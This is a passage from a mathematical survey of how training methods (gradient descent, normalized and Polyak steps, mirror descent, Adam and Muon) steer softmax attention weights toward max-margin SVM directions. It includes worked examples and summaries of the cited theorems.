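For the direction, rescale W to the norm of W_mm. Unless the two matrices are equal, the rescaled W must violate at least one SVM constraint, because W_mm is the only matrix of that norm that satisfies them all. To form the three groups of inputs described earlier, the proof picks a small tolerance ν and looks at the optimal token's smallest lead under the rescaled W:

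- If the lead is at most 1 + 0.3ν, nearly all the misplaced attention is on tokens close behind the optimal one. The average lead, weighted by that attention, is at most 1 + 0.5ν.
- If the lead is between 1 + 0.3ν and 1 + 0.8ν, the average lead is at most 1 + ν.
- If the lead is larger still, the average lead may be far above 1 + ν, but the softmax is so saturated that the input contributes very little to the gradient.

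Under W_mm, every average lead is at least 1. For inputs with a lead of at most 1 + 0.8ν, moving along W therefore lowers the loss at most 1 + ν times as fast as moving along W_mm. Inputs with larger leads could exceed this bound, but their gradients are smaller than those of the inputs with the smallest leads by a factor of order exp(−0.5ν‖W‖/‖W_mm‖). Once W is large, the 0.5ν of slack from the inputs with the smallest leads offsets any excess from the inputs with larger leads.

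The negative gradient's component along W_mm is at least 1 − ε times its component along W, where ε = ν/(1 + ν). Each step therefore adds nearly as much to W's component along W_mm as to W's norm. In the proof, ε shrinks like t^(−3/4) as W grows, so after t steps the component falls short of the norm by an amount of order t^(1/4). Dividing this gap by the norm, which is of order t, gives the t^(−3/4) in the theorem.

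The exponent is partly the result of a simplification in the proof. The norm needed for a given ε is of order (1/ε)·log(1/ε), and the proof replaces the logarithm with a cube root. The true rate may well be faster. For logistic regression, Vasudeva and colleagues cite rates of 1/t for normalized gradient descent and 1/t² with momentum added, both up to logarithmic factors. They leave proving a rate for attention with momentum to future work.

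### The Polyak step

The Polyak rule sets the step size from the current excess loss:

ηₜ = (L(W) − L*) / (2‖∇L(W)‖²).

The Polyak step size requires the loss floor L*, which we can compute from the token scores when the value head is fixed. Each step moves W a distance of (L(W) − L*)/(2‖∇L(W)‖), which is the step size times the gradient's length. Near saturation, and once the direction has settled, this distance is about ‖W_mm‖/2 because the excess loss decays exponentially. Each step then increases the selected token's lead over its neighbor tokens by about 0.5 and cuts the excess loss by roughly 40%. As with normalized steps, the shrinking gradient no longer slows training.

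Vasudeva and colleagues prove the same t^(−3/4) bound on the cosine for a Polyak step size, but only while the attention on each optimal token stays below a fixed cap. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the limit in which all attention goes to the optimal tokens.

The comparison used 20 synthetic inputs of six tokens each in 100 dimensions. Normalized gradient descent was much faster than ordinary gradient descent at lowering the loss, saturating the softmax and aligning W with W_mm. Momentum made it faster, and the Polyak step was faster than plain normalized gradient descent on every measure. Both adaptive methods had a maximum step size. Once the Polyak step reaches its maximum, the method becomes ordinary gradient descent with a large constant step, so its progress is fast at first and slows later.

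This experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With these settings, the theorem requires the squared length of a noise token to be more than 1,000 times its inner product with noise tokens from other inputs, but in 100 dimensions the ratio is typically about 10. The runs still matched the predicted behavior, which suggests that fast alignment doesn't require noise tokens to be so nearly orthogonal.

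Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Normalized and Polyak steps on small batches trained the model much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and about as fast as Adam. They were also faster than ordinary steps on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments. But on image data, normalized steps were slower than ordinary ones, and Adam had no clear advantage.

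The BERT experiments show that rescaling the steps helps on these language tasks, but faster convergence to a max-margin direction may not be the reason. The experiments measured training and test performance, not the direction of any attention matrix.

### Rates for next-token prediction

*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) summarizes a finite-time analysis by Huang and colleagues of a one-layer transformer trained on synthetic data to predict the next token rather than classify a whole input. The analysis assumes that each token always has the same successor. In this setting, normalized gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss exponentially fast but converges to the max-margin solution at a slower than exponential rate.

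Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang allow a token to have several successors, so the model has to use the context to choose among them. They also prove that the loss approaches its optimum exponentially fast, but for linear and ReLU attention, which have no softmax over the tokens. They train only the strengths of a few associations inside W, so most of the matrix's structure is fixed before training starts.

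A fast drop in the loss therefore doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same direction if it trained every entry of W. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang construct a dataset on which gradient descent on the full matrix, starting from zero, converges to a direction about 55 degrees away from the matrix they built by hand.

### When training stops early

With a constant step size, as with a fixed weight decay, attention can look settled long before W reaches the SVM direction. In the running example, p is still 10 degrees from the SVM direction after half a million steps, and its direction still depends on the path from the origin. A step size that decays toward zero, as in many training schedules, lengthens the delay because time in the growth law is the sum of the step sizes.

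A cosine of 0.9 at the end of training is therefore compatible with the theory but only weak evidence for it. The growth rate of the norm of W is a second check. If the heuristic applies, each tenfold increase in training time should add about 2.3‖W_mm‖ to the norm, or half as much with squared loss. A norm that has leveled off suggests a finite solution, weight decay or numerical limits, in which case more training may not bring W closer to the SVM direction.

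Numerical precision can limit how closely the weights align. Single-precision weights can't represent changes smaller than about one part in ten million. In the running example, with a step size of 0.002, the updates become too small to change p after about two million steps. Its norm is then about 10, and it stops about 9 degrees short of the SVM direction. Steps of constant length don't have this problem at such norms, because they don't shrink with the gradient.

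## Which norm is minimized: separate keys and queries, and other optimizers

Many matrices W satisfy the constraints of an attention SVM. When gradient descent trains W directly, the predicted direction of W is that of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm among them. Real transformers train K and Q separately, usually with an optimizer other than plain gradient descent. The constraints stay the same, but either difference can change which norm training minimizes and therefore the predicted direction.

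### Why two matrices lead to the nuclear norm

Suppose first that K and Q are single numbers k and q with product w. Then ½(k² + q²) is at least |w|, and it equals |w| when k and q have the same absolute value.

For matrices, the singular values of W take the place of |w|. They are the factors by which W stretches space along perpendicular directions. Their sum is the nuclear norm ‖W‖_*, while the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. The singular value decomposition factors W as UΣVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Setting K = UΣ^(1/2) and Q = VΣ^(1/2) gives KQᵀ = W, and both ‖K‖² and ‖Q‖² then equal ‖W‖_*. No other pair with this product has a smaller total, because

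‖W‖_* = trace(UᵀKQᵀV) ≤ ‖K‖·‖Q‖ ≤ ½(‖K‖² + ‖Q‖²).

The limit ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖² ≤ 2R therefore allows exactly those products KQᵀ whose nuclear norm is at most R, as long as K and Q have enough columns to form them.

Tarzanagh and colleagues follow the lowest-loss pair K̄, Q̄ under this limit as R grows. They prove that K̄Q̄ᵀ/R approaches the set of normalized solutions to

minimize ‖W‖_* subject to the attention SVM's constraints and rank(W) ≤ m,

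where m is the number of columns in K and Q. As in the theorem for W, every input needs a single optimal token and the SVM needs a solution. The limit is a set because the nuclear norm can have many minimizers. If W is diagonal with entries β₁ and β₂ and the only constraint is β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point between them have nuclear norm 1.

The rank condition makes the problem nonconvex, but it has no effect when m ≥ d, and often none for smaller m. Like the Frobenius solution, every nuclear-norm solution has rank at most n, because any part of W that maps all the queries to zero would add to the norm without changing a logit. With 50 inputs and m = 64, we can therefore drop the rank condition and solve a convex problem. With thousands of inputs, this bound is too large to help, but we can still drop the condition if we find one solution of the convex problem with rank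 at most m.

Unlike the Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm also favors low rank. Spreading a fixed sum of singular values over more directions lowers the Frobenius norm but leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. For example, a matrix with two singular values of 1 has the same nuclear norm as a matrix with one singular value of 2, but its Frobenius norm is 1.41 instead of 2.

A problem with two inputs shows the difference. Input 1 has the query (1, 0) and the better token (1, 0.5), and input 2 has the query (0, 1) and the better token (1, −0.5). The worse token is (0, 0) in both.

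| Norm minimized | Rows of W | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | (0.8, 0.8), (0.4, −0.4) | 1.13, 0.57 | 1.26 | 1.70 |
| Nuclear | (1, 1), (0, 0) | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The nuclear-norm solution maps both queries to the same vector, (1, 0), and uses only the coordinate that the two better tokens share. The two solutions are 27 degrees apart.

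If all inputs share one query, every solution has rank one. A rank-one matrix has a single nonzero singular value, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal and the two SVMs have the same solution. The running example has only one query, so training K and Q separately does not change the predicted direction.

### Gradient flow on diagonal weights

The path theorem describes the best pair of K and Q at each size, but gradient descent could end at another stationary point because the SVM is not convex in K and Q. Also, no fixed step size satisfies the usual condition throughout training, because the bound on how fast the gradient with respect to K can change is proportional to ‖Q‖, which grows without limit.

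Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, avoid the second problem by taking infinitely small steps. They use the exponential loss and a fixed value head, and their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each input has a single optimal token, and its other tokens all have the same score. (Small differences are allowed, according to a remark.)
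- K and Q are diagonal and have at least d columns. In each position j, the product kⱼqⱼ starts at zero, but kⱼ and qⱼ are not both zero.
- The initial loss is small.
- W(t)/μ(t) has a limit, where μ(t) is the smallest logit gap between an optimal token and another token in its input.

By the theorem, this limit is a solution of the nuclear-norm SVM restricted to diagonal matrices. For a diagonal W with entries βⱼ = kⱼqⱼ, the nuclear norm is |β₁| + … + |β_d|, so the solution tends to have many zeros on its diagonal.

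The initial loss counts as "small" if it does not exceed the loss of any model that puts all its attention on non-optimal tokens in one input and selects the optimal token in every other input. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so no input can end up with all its attention on non-optimal tokens. This is a strong requirement. Attention starts out uniform because β starts at zero, so with n inputs of T tokens each, all with the same scores, the optimal token must outscore the others by roughly T·ln n. For 100 inputs of ten tokens, the gap is about 46.

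The last assumption is the most convenient one. Sheen and colleagues prove what limit the direction must have if it converges, but they do not prove that it converges.

### The change of variables and the optimality conditions

The proof replaces kⱼ and qⱼ with

w₊ = (kⱼ + qⱼ)/√2 and w₋ = (kⱼ − qⱼ)/√2,

so that βⱼ = (w₊² − w₋²)/2. Let Gⱼ be the negative derivative of the loss with respect to βⱼ. By the chain rule, w₊ grows at the rate w₊Gⱼ and w₋ at the rate −w₋Gⱼ. If both start at ωⱼ, then

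βⱼ(t) = ωⱼ² sinh(2Aⱼ(t)), where Aⱼ(t) is the integral of Gⱼ up to time t.

If we trained β directly, βⱼ would equal Aⱼ. With two factors, βⱼ grows exponentially in Aⱼ, so a coordinate with a modest lead in Aⱼ soon becomes much larger than the others.

To show that the limit solves the SVM, Sheen and colleagues check the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are necessary and sufficient for a solution of this convex problem. The logit gap of token t in input i is the dot product of β and cᵢₜ, where cᵢₜ is the entrywise product of zᵢ and x̂ᵢ − xᵢₜ. The first condition is that every gap is at least 1. It holds because the small initial loss ensures that every optimal token eventually has the highest logit, and dividing by μ makes the smallest gap exactly 1.

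The second condition requires numbers λᵢₜ ≥ 0 for which the sum of λᵢₜcᵢₜ has the entry 1 wherever the solution is positive, −1 wherever it is negative, and something between −1 and 1 wherever it is zero. The equal-score assumption makes G a sum of the vectors cᵢₜ with nonnegative coefficients. We can therefore take λᵢₜ to be twice the accumulated coefficient of cᵢₜ, divided by ln μ. The j-th entry of the sum is then

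2Aⱼ/ln μ = arcsinh(βⱼ/ωⱼ²)/ln μ.

If βⱼ grows in proportion to μ, this ratio tends to 1 or −1. If βⱼ grows more slowly, the ratio stays between −1 and 1, up to a vanishing error. The starting sizes ωⱼ only add a constant to the logarithm, so they don't affect the limit.

Finally, λᵢₜ must vanish for every token whose gap is larger than 1 in the limit. The softmax weight of such a token decays exponentially faster than the weights of the neighbor tokens, so its share of the accumulated gradient goes to zero.

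### An example with one constraint

Take one input with two tokens, the query (1, 1) and a difference of (2, 1) between the better token and the worse one. For a diagonal W, the only constraint is

2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.

Minimizing the Frobenius norm gives (0.4, 0.2), which is proportional to (2, 1). Minimizing the nuclear norm gives (0.5, 0), because a unit of β₁ adds twice as much to the logit gap as a unit of β₂ but increases the norm by the same amount. Without the restriction to diagonal matrices, minimizing either norm would give the same solution, since there is only one query.

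The gradient here always points along (2, 1), so A₂ is half of A₁ and we can compute β exactly. If both coordinates start with the same ω, then β points along (2, 1), the Frobenius direction, early in training, while the sinh is nearly linear. It turns toward (1, 0), the nuclear-norm direction, only as it outgrows ω². The table gives the angle between β and the nuclear-norm direction, which is 26.6 degrees from the Frobenius direction.

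| Starting size ω | Logit gap 5 | Logit gap 10 | Logit gap 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6° | 1.8° | 1.3° |
| 1 | 21.2° | 16.8° | 12.6° |
| 3 | 26.4° | 26.0° | 24.8° |

The theorem gives the same limit for every ω, but the softmax is nearly saturated at a logit gap of 10, so a layer that starts with large weights can finish training while still pointing nearly in the Frobenius direction. Small initial weights are therefore better for testing the nuclear-norm bias. With large ones, the expected result is a mixture of the Frobenius and nuclear-norm directions.

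### General K and Q

A second theorem by Sheen and colleagues drops the diagonal restriction, at a price. The optimal tokens of different inputs must be orthogonal, and so must their queries. Each query must be parallel to its own input's optimal token. The non-optimal tokens must come in pairs that mirror each other across the line through the optimal token. The starting matrices must share a set of singular directions with the data, in the form

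K(0) = U_K Λ_K Vᵀ and Q(0) = U_Q Λ_Q Vᵀ,

where the Λ matrices are diagonal and the columns of U_K and U_Q include the directions of the optimal tokens and the queries. Gradient flow then preserves this form. The two tokens in a mirrored pair always have equal softmax weight, so the sideways parts of their gradients cancel, and only the diagonal matrices change.

This theorem gives less support to the nuclear-norm prediction than it seems to. On such data, each input has its own singular value, and the input's constraints bound only that value. Making every singular value as small as its input allows minimizes both the sum of the singular values and the sum of their squares, so the nuclear-norm and Frobenius-norm SVMs have the same solution. Among the gradient-flow results, only the diagonal theorem covers cases where the two solutions can differ.

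Experiments by Tarzanagh and colleagues do distinguish them, on data that neither theorem covers. They generated 100 random problems, each with six inputs of eight tokens in ten dimensions, drawing tokens, queries and value heads from the unit sphere. On each problem they trained W, and separately K and Q, by normalized gradient descent with steps of length 0.1. The largest softmax weight in each input approached 1 under both parameterizations. They then solved both SVMs for the tokens that training had selected. The correlation between W and the Frobenius solution rose to 1, as did the correlation between KQᵀ and the nuclear-norm solution. Because the SVMs used the tokens that training had selected, this tests the predicted direction but not whether training finds the optimal tokens. In further experiments on that question, the share of runs that reached the global direction grew with d,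 both for W and for K and Q.

### Mirror descent

Mirror descent changes which norm is minimized by changing the update rule. Julistiono and colleagues study a family of these methods, each defined by an exponent b > 1. Each step replaces every entry w of W with sign(w)·|w|^(b−1), subtracts the step size times the gradient, and then reverses the replacement. For b = 2 this is gradient descent.

They prove that the direction of W converges to the solution of an attention SVM that minimizes the ℓ_b norm of W's entries, (Σ|w|^b)^(1/b). The theorem is local and has the same kinds of conditions on the starting point and step size as the theorem for gradient descent. For the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1, the solution is (0.369, 0.261) when b = 3 and (0.4998, 0.0005) when b = 1.1. For diagonal matrices, an exponent close to 1 therefore gives nearly the same sparse solution as the nuclear norm. For general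 matrices the two differ, because a matrix can have low rank even if none of its entries are zero.

After k steps, the norm of W is at least of order log k. This also holds for b = 2, so it proves the lower half of the logarithmic growth law for ordinary gradient descent near a locally optimal direction. The paper measures the error in direction by a Bregman divergence, a generalized squared distance, and bounds it as follows:

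| Exponent | Bound on the error after k steps |
|---|---|
| b > 2 | log log k / log k |
| b = 2 | (log log k)² / log k |
| b < 2 | 1 / (log k)^(b−1) |

For b = 2, the error is one minus the cosine, so the theorem guarantees only that the angle shrinks at least as fast as log log k/√(log k). The bound is weakest for exponents close to 1. With b = 1.1, log k must become 1,024 times as large to halve the bound, so at any realistic number of steps the theorem places almost no limit on the error.

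In synthetic experiments with b = 1.75, 2 and 3, the average error over 100 trials went to zero only for the SVM with the matching exponent. Julistiono and colleagues also trained transformers of three sizes to classify movie reviews. Test accuracy was between 83.4% and 83.7% for b = 1.1, between 81.0% and 82.3% for gradient descent, and between 81.9% and 82.6% for b = 3. They attribute the advantage of b = 1.1 to sparser weights, and the key matrices did have fewer large entries (18,206, against 27,224 under gradient descent). But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because b = 3 favors less sparse weights than gradient descent and was still more accurate at two of the three sizes.

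They also had GPT-4o write short sample reviews and name the pivotal word in each, then looked at which words attention favored. In three of the five examples shown in the main text, mirror descent with b = 1.1 did better than gradient descent. This comparison measures agreement with a reader's idea of importance, which is different from the token score. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mirror descent was about as accurate as Adam, the most common optimizer for transformers.

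### Sign descent and Adam

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small constant ε. Without the averaging and ε, Adam is sign descent.

A literature search found no theorem that identifies the limiting direction of softmax attention under sign descent, Adam or Muon. The closest paper, *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024), analyzes sign descent on trainable queries and keys through several stages of training but does not derive an SVM.

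In the running example, sign descent from the origin always moves p along (−1, 1), because the negative gradient always has a negative first entry and a positive second one. The solution of C's SVM also points in this direction if we minimize the max norm of p, which is the largest absolute value of its entries. Gradient descent approaches a direction 39 degrees away.

This pattern has been proved for linear classifiers on separable data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the largest margin for the max norm when ε is zero. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this to any number of classes. The error in the margin shrinks like t^(−1/2) for sign descent and like t^(−1/3) for Adam.

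Their classifier gives class c the logit e_cᵀWh, where h is the data point and e_c is the one-hot vector for class c. This is also the attention logit of a token e_c for a query h, so the theorem covers an attention layer in which every input contains the same orthonormal tokens and the loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax weight on the correct one. It doesn't cover training through a value head, where the loss is no longer convex.

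In practice ε is positive, typically 10⁻⁸, and this changes the limit. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, Adam divides by nearly the same number for every weight and behaves like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out how long the change takes for step sizes that decay like t^(−a). For a between 1/3 and 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after on the order of (log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) steps, but the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin at that point. The number of steps it needs to come within a fixed distance of the best Euclidean margin grows like a power of 1/ε.

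The running example has the same two time scales. With the correlation loss, a constant step size of 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no averaging, Adam's updates stop resembling sign descent after about 17,000 steps. The angle between p and gradient descent's limit then takes about a trillion steps to fall by half. In this example, the max-norm SVM therefore predicts the result of a run of ordinary length better than the Euclidean SVM does, although the Euclidean SVM gives the true limit. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) observed the early phase in small image classifiers, where Adam with default settings behaved like sign descent just after the model had fitted all its training data.

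### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, in its ideal form sets all nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1 before each step. Without the averaging, this is steepest descent for the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained this way on separable data converges to the largest spectral-norm margin. For the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1, that solution is (1/3, 1/3). The spectral norm has the opposite tendency to the nuclear norm, because raising the smaller singular values to match the largest does not increase the spectral norm.

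Practical versions of Muon approximate this operation. They divide the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values toward 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this approximation changes the limit for linear classifiers to the Frobenius one. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division leaves a matrix close to zero, where the polynomial is nearly linear, so the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run.

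One of their examples has the same constraint as ours. With a positive constant, the ratio β₁/β₂ approaches 2, as under the Frobenius norm. If the constant is zero and the polynomial still runs five times, the ratio settles between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither norm. As with Adam, the size of the constant affects how long the first phase lasts.

Training K and Q separately may matter less for Muon than for gradient descent. If K and Q each have spectral norm at most √R, their product W has spectral norm at most R, and if they have enough columns, they can produce every W within that limit. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove the regularization-path theorem for any norm on W, so the path under this limit leads to the spectral-norm SVM, but nobody has shown that Muon follows this path.

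### What carries over to deeper networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, go beyond linear models to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They show that if the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin and the learning rate decays suitably, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a max-margin problem. The norm in that problem is the max norm for Adam without ε, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for ideal Muon. When they trained small networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, methods built on a given norm reached the largest margins in that norm.

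Softmax attention is not homogeneous, because the output stays an average of the same token values however much we scale up K and Q. Gronich and Vardi leave non-homogeneous models as an open problem.

Most of these theorems also assume that every step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier when using one example per step, while full-batch Adam favors the max norm. Sign descent with momentum keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size.

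## Training the value head at the same time

In an ordinary transformer, gradient descent trains the value head v along with the attention weights. The token scores then change during training, so we can't define the optimal token beforehand as the one that scores highest under a fixed head.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradients for logits and values and describe a feedback loop between them. Gradient descent raises a token's logit if its value lowers the loss more than the attention-weighted average value does. It also adjusts each value mainly to suit the positions that attend to it. A token with an early lead therefore gets more attention, and its value improves faster. They compare the loop to expectation–maximization, a classical clustering algorithm, but only as an analogy, and they don't prove that training converges.

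When the value head trains at the same time, the starting point can determine which token attention selects. Suppose a single input has label +1 and two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), with keys equal to the tokens. Under very small steps, a's score rises in proportion to its attention weight s_a, and b's rises in proportion to 4s_b because b is twice as long. If a starts with the higher score and more than 80% of the attention, its score lead grows because s_a is larger than 4s_b, and its logit lead grows because it has the higher score. Neither lead can reverse, so attention stays on a. Other starting points lead to b in the same way.

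When all weights start at zero, the value head v has to change first, because every score is zero when v = 0 and the attention weights have no gradient. The first step makes v proportional to the average token (0.5, 1), which gives b a score four times as high as a's, and attention ends up selecting b. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar order in a different attention model with small initial weights. In that model, the key and query matrices stay near their initial size throughout the first stage, while other weights grow.

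### Optimal tokens by label margin

To define optimality without a fixed head, choose one token x̂ᵢ from every input and classify the chosen tokens with an ordinary SVM:

minimize ‖v‖ subject to Yᵢ · vᵀx̂ᵢ ≥ 1 for every input i.

The margin of its solution v_mm is Γ = 1/‖v_mm‖, which Tarzanagh and colleagues call the label margin. The optimal tokens are now the ones with the largest label margin. In the two-token example, choosing a gives a label margin of 1 and choosing b gives 2, so b is optimal even though training can get stuck on a. With several inputs, the choices are optimal only as a set, because one head must classify all the chosen tokens.

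The theorem also requires that mixing in other tokens strictly reduces the label margin. Let ŝᵢ be the softmax weight on the chosen token of input i. For some constant c > 0 and every p, the label margin of the attention outputs must be at most

Γ − c · maxᵢ(1 − ŝᵢ).

This holds, for example, if every input contains the token Yᵢ·w for some fixed vector w and all its other tokens are shorter than w by at least a fixed amount. The label margin can't exceed the length of the shortest attention output, and putting any weight on a shorter token shortens the output for that input. Here Γ equals ‖w‖, and c is the difference between ‖w‖ and the length of the longest other token.

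The condition makes every chosen token a support vector of the label SVM. If a chosen token were not a support vector, we could mix a little of another token into that input without reducing the label margin. If attention can select any combination of tokens, the condition also implies that each chosen token has the highest score in its input under v_mm, so it is optimal for the final head by the old definition. The converse is false. In the two-token example, a also has the highest score under the head that fits a, but choosing a does not meet the condition.

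Magen and colleagues prove part of this condition, rather than assuming it, for their data with some wrong labels. They show that when the signal is strong enough, moving attention away from the signal token of a correctly labeled input reduces the label margin.

### Both weights reach a max-margin solution

In the first joint theorem, Tarzanagh and colleagues minimize the logistic loss over v and p with ‖v‖ ≤ r and ‖p‖ ≤ R. They assume that the label-margin condition holds and that the attention SVM for the chosen tokens has a solution. As r and R grow, v converges in direction to v_mm, and p converges in direction to the attention SVM's solution.

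The argument extends the one for a fixed head. When r is large, the loss depends mainly on the smallest label margin of any input. By the condition, misplacing a fraction q of the attention reduces that margin by at least cq. The reduction is at most Mq for some constant M, because v_mm still achieves a margin within Mq of the original. As before, q is of order exp(−mR) for an attention margin of m, so for large R the best p has the largest attention margin.

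Under a similar label-margin assumption, Julistiono and colleagues extend this joint result to the case where W and v are measured in the ℓ_b norms associated with mirror descent.

### Inputs that are not support vectors

Often some inputs are easy to classify. Their tokens lie beyond the label margin, so the layer can leave some attention on other tokens without reducing Γ. The second joint theorem covers this case. For inputs whose chosen tokens are support vectors of the label SVM, p must still satisfy the usual constraints. For all other inputs, the required logit lead drops from 1 to 0:

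minimize ‖p‖ subject to (k̂ᵢ − kᵢₜ)ᵀp ≥ 1 if x̂ᵢ is a support vector, and ≥ 0 otherwise.

Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate the difference with three inputs in the plane. Each input has a worse token at (0, 0) and one better token. The keys equal the tokens, and the best head points along (0, 1). The coordinates below reproduce this geometry. Inputs 1 and 2 have label +1 and better tokens (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), and input 3 has label −1 and better token (1, −1). All three are support vectors, with v_mm = (0, 1) and a label margin of 1.

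If the first token moves up to (0.5, 1.5), the solution v_mm stays the same, but the token's score becomes 1.5, so it is no longer a support vector. Up to a third of input 1's attention can then stay on (0, 0) without reducing the label margin.

| First token | Problem | Solution p | Logit leads in inputs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Attention SVM | (1.33, 0.33) | 1, 1.67, 1 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | Attention SVM | (1.25, 0.25) | 1, 1.5, 1 |
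| (0.5, 1.5) | Relaxed SVM | (1, 0) | 0.5, 1, 1 |

The relaxed direction differs from that of the ordinary attention SVM by about 11 degrees. It gives input 1 a smaller lead so that the two support vectors get the largest possible lead. In the plots by Tarzanagh and colleagues, p converges to the relaxed direction when they train both vectors. To predict p for a layer with a trained head, we therefore first have to solve the label SVM to find its support vectors.

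The direction p takes depends on how fast r grows compared with R, which the theorem's statement doesn't specify. Along (1, 0), misplaced attention adds about exp(−1.5r − 0.5R) to the loss of input 1 and about exp(−r − R) to the losses of the other two. The first amount is no larger than the second only if r ≥ R. If r stays fixed while R grows, the head is effectively fixed, and p goes to the ordinary solution (1.25, 0.25) instead.

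The second theorem also assumes that the softmax weight on every chosen token tends to 1. Suppose the first token is at (−0.5, 1.5). The relaxed solution is then (1.5, 0.5), which gives this token a lead of 0. If r grows much faster than R, nothing pushes the token's softmax weight far above the two-thirds that the label margin requires, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Both results concern regularization paths. Tarzanagh and colleagues name the convergence of gradient descent on v and p together as an immediate open problem.

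### Rates for joint gradient descent

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that W converges for one kind of data. Each input has one optimal token drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation αρ in every coordinate, where α is larger than some constant above 1. The other tokens are Gaussian with standard deviation ρ. The label is the sign of the optimal token's dot product with a fixed vector. The theorems are stated for two tokens per input, but they extend to more if the non-optimal tokens in an input have equal scores at every step.

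The dimension must be at least of order α⁴n⁴, up to a logarithm, so 100 inputs require more than 100 million dimensions. Tokens are then nearly orthogonal, and v could fit the labels with any choice of tokens. For orthogonal tokens of length ‖x̂ᵢ‖, the label margin is

1 / √(Σᵢ 1/‖x̂ᵢ‖²).

The long tokens therefore give about α times the label margin of the short ones. The tokens defined as optimal in these theorems are also optimal by label margin because they are longer.

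Training starts from zero and uses the exponential loss. At step t, v moves a distance of η(t+1)^(−2/3) and W moves η/(t+1), each against its own gradient. The norm of v can therefore grow at most like t^(1/3), and the norm of W at most like log t. W takes shorter steps to compensate for the loss surface becoming more sharply curved as v grows.

The training loss falls at least as fast as

exp(−CηB·t^(1/3)/√n),

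where C is a constant and B = αρ√(1.5d) bounds the token lengths. Doubling the exponent takes eight times as many steps.

The proof tracks three properties together. The losses of any two inputs stay within a constant factor of each other, the score gap between the optimal token and the other token grows at least like t^(1/3), and the optimal token's softmax weight never drops below one half. Attention therefore cannot switch to the other token while the value head is being trained. These properties also keep the gradient for v at least proportional to the loss, so each step reduces the loss by a fraction of order t^(−2/3). Multiplying these reductions across steps gives the t^(1/3) in the exponent.

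For the attention weights, the cosine between W and the attention SVM solution is at least

1 − ε − C_ε/log t

for any tolerance ε > 0, once t is large enough. This is much slower than the t^(−3/4) rate for a fixed head because the prescribed steps for W shrink. The wait also grows quickly as ε gets smaller. Under an extra condition on the token lengths, the required t is of order exp(ε^(−4/3)). Ignoring constants, that is about 2 billion steps for ε = 0.1 and 4 × 10²³ for ε = 0.05.

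For the head v, the theorem guarantees only that v eventually achieves a quarter of the best label margin on the optimal tokens, minus a term that vanishes slowly. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that v converges in direction to the max-margin head at a rate of t^(−η), because a head with a quarter of the best margin can be up to about 76 degrees away from the max-margin direction. The theorems therefore establish the max-margin direction for W, up to ε, but not for v.

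In experiments on the same kind of data, normalized and Polyak steps again aligned W faster than ordinary gradient descent did, and they also aligned v faster. The normalized steps did not shrink with t, so these runs did not test the schedule in the theorems.

With different data and steps, the head may be the only part that converges to a max-margin direction. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) train v and W to decide whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of "ab" and "ba" pairs, which is true exactly when its first and last letters match. Both weights grow quickly until a linear classifier can separate the attention outputs. After that, W barely changes, while v grows logarithmically and its direction converges to that of the max-margin separator of those outputs. The loss falls like 1/t.

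The difference in step sizes helps explain the contrast. Huang and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps in the second phase and divide the attention logits by a large constant, which keeps later changes in attention small. The gradient for W also shrinks as training v lowers the loss. Vasudeva and colleagues set the length of each step directly, so W keeps moving however small its gradient is.

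### Trained values and free logits

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* removes the keys and queries altogether. Gradient flow trains a vector of logits directly, together with a separate value vector for each entry. The loss is logistic and depends on the projection of the averaged value onto a fixed target direction. If uⱼ is the projection of value j, sⱼ its softmax weight and ū the weighted average of the projections, then for a target of length 1

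- uⱼ grows at the rate g·sⱼ,
- the logit of entry j grows at the rate g·sⱼ(uⱼ − ū),

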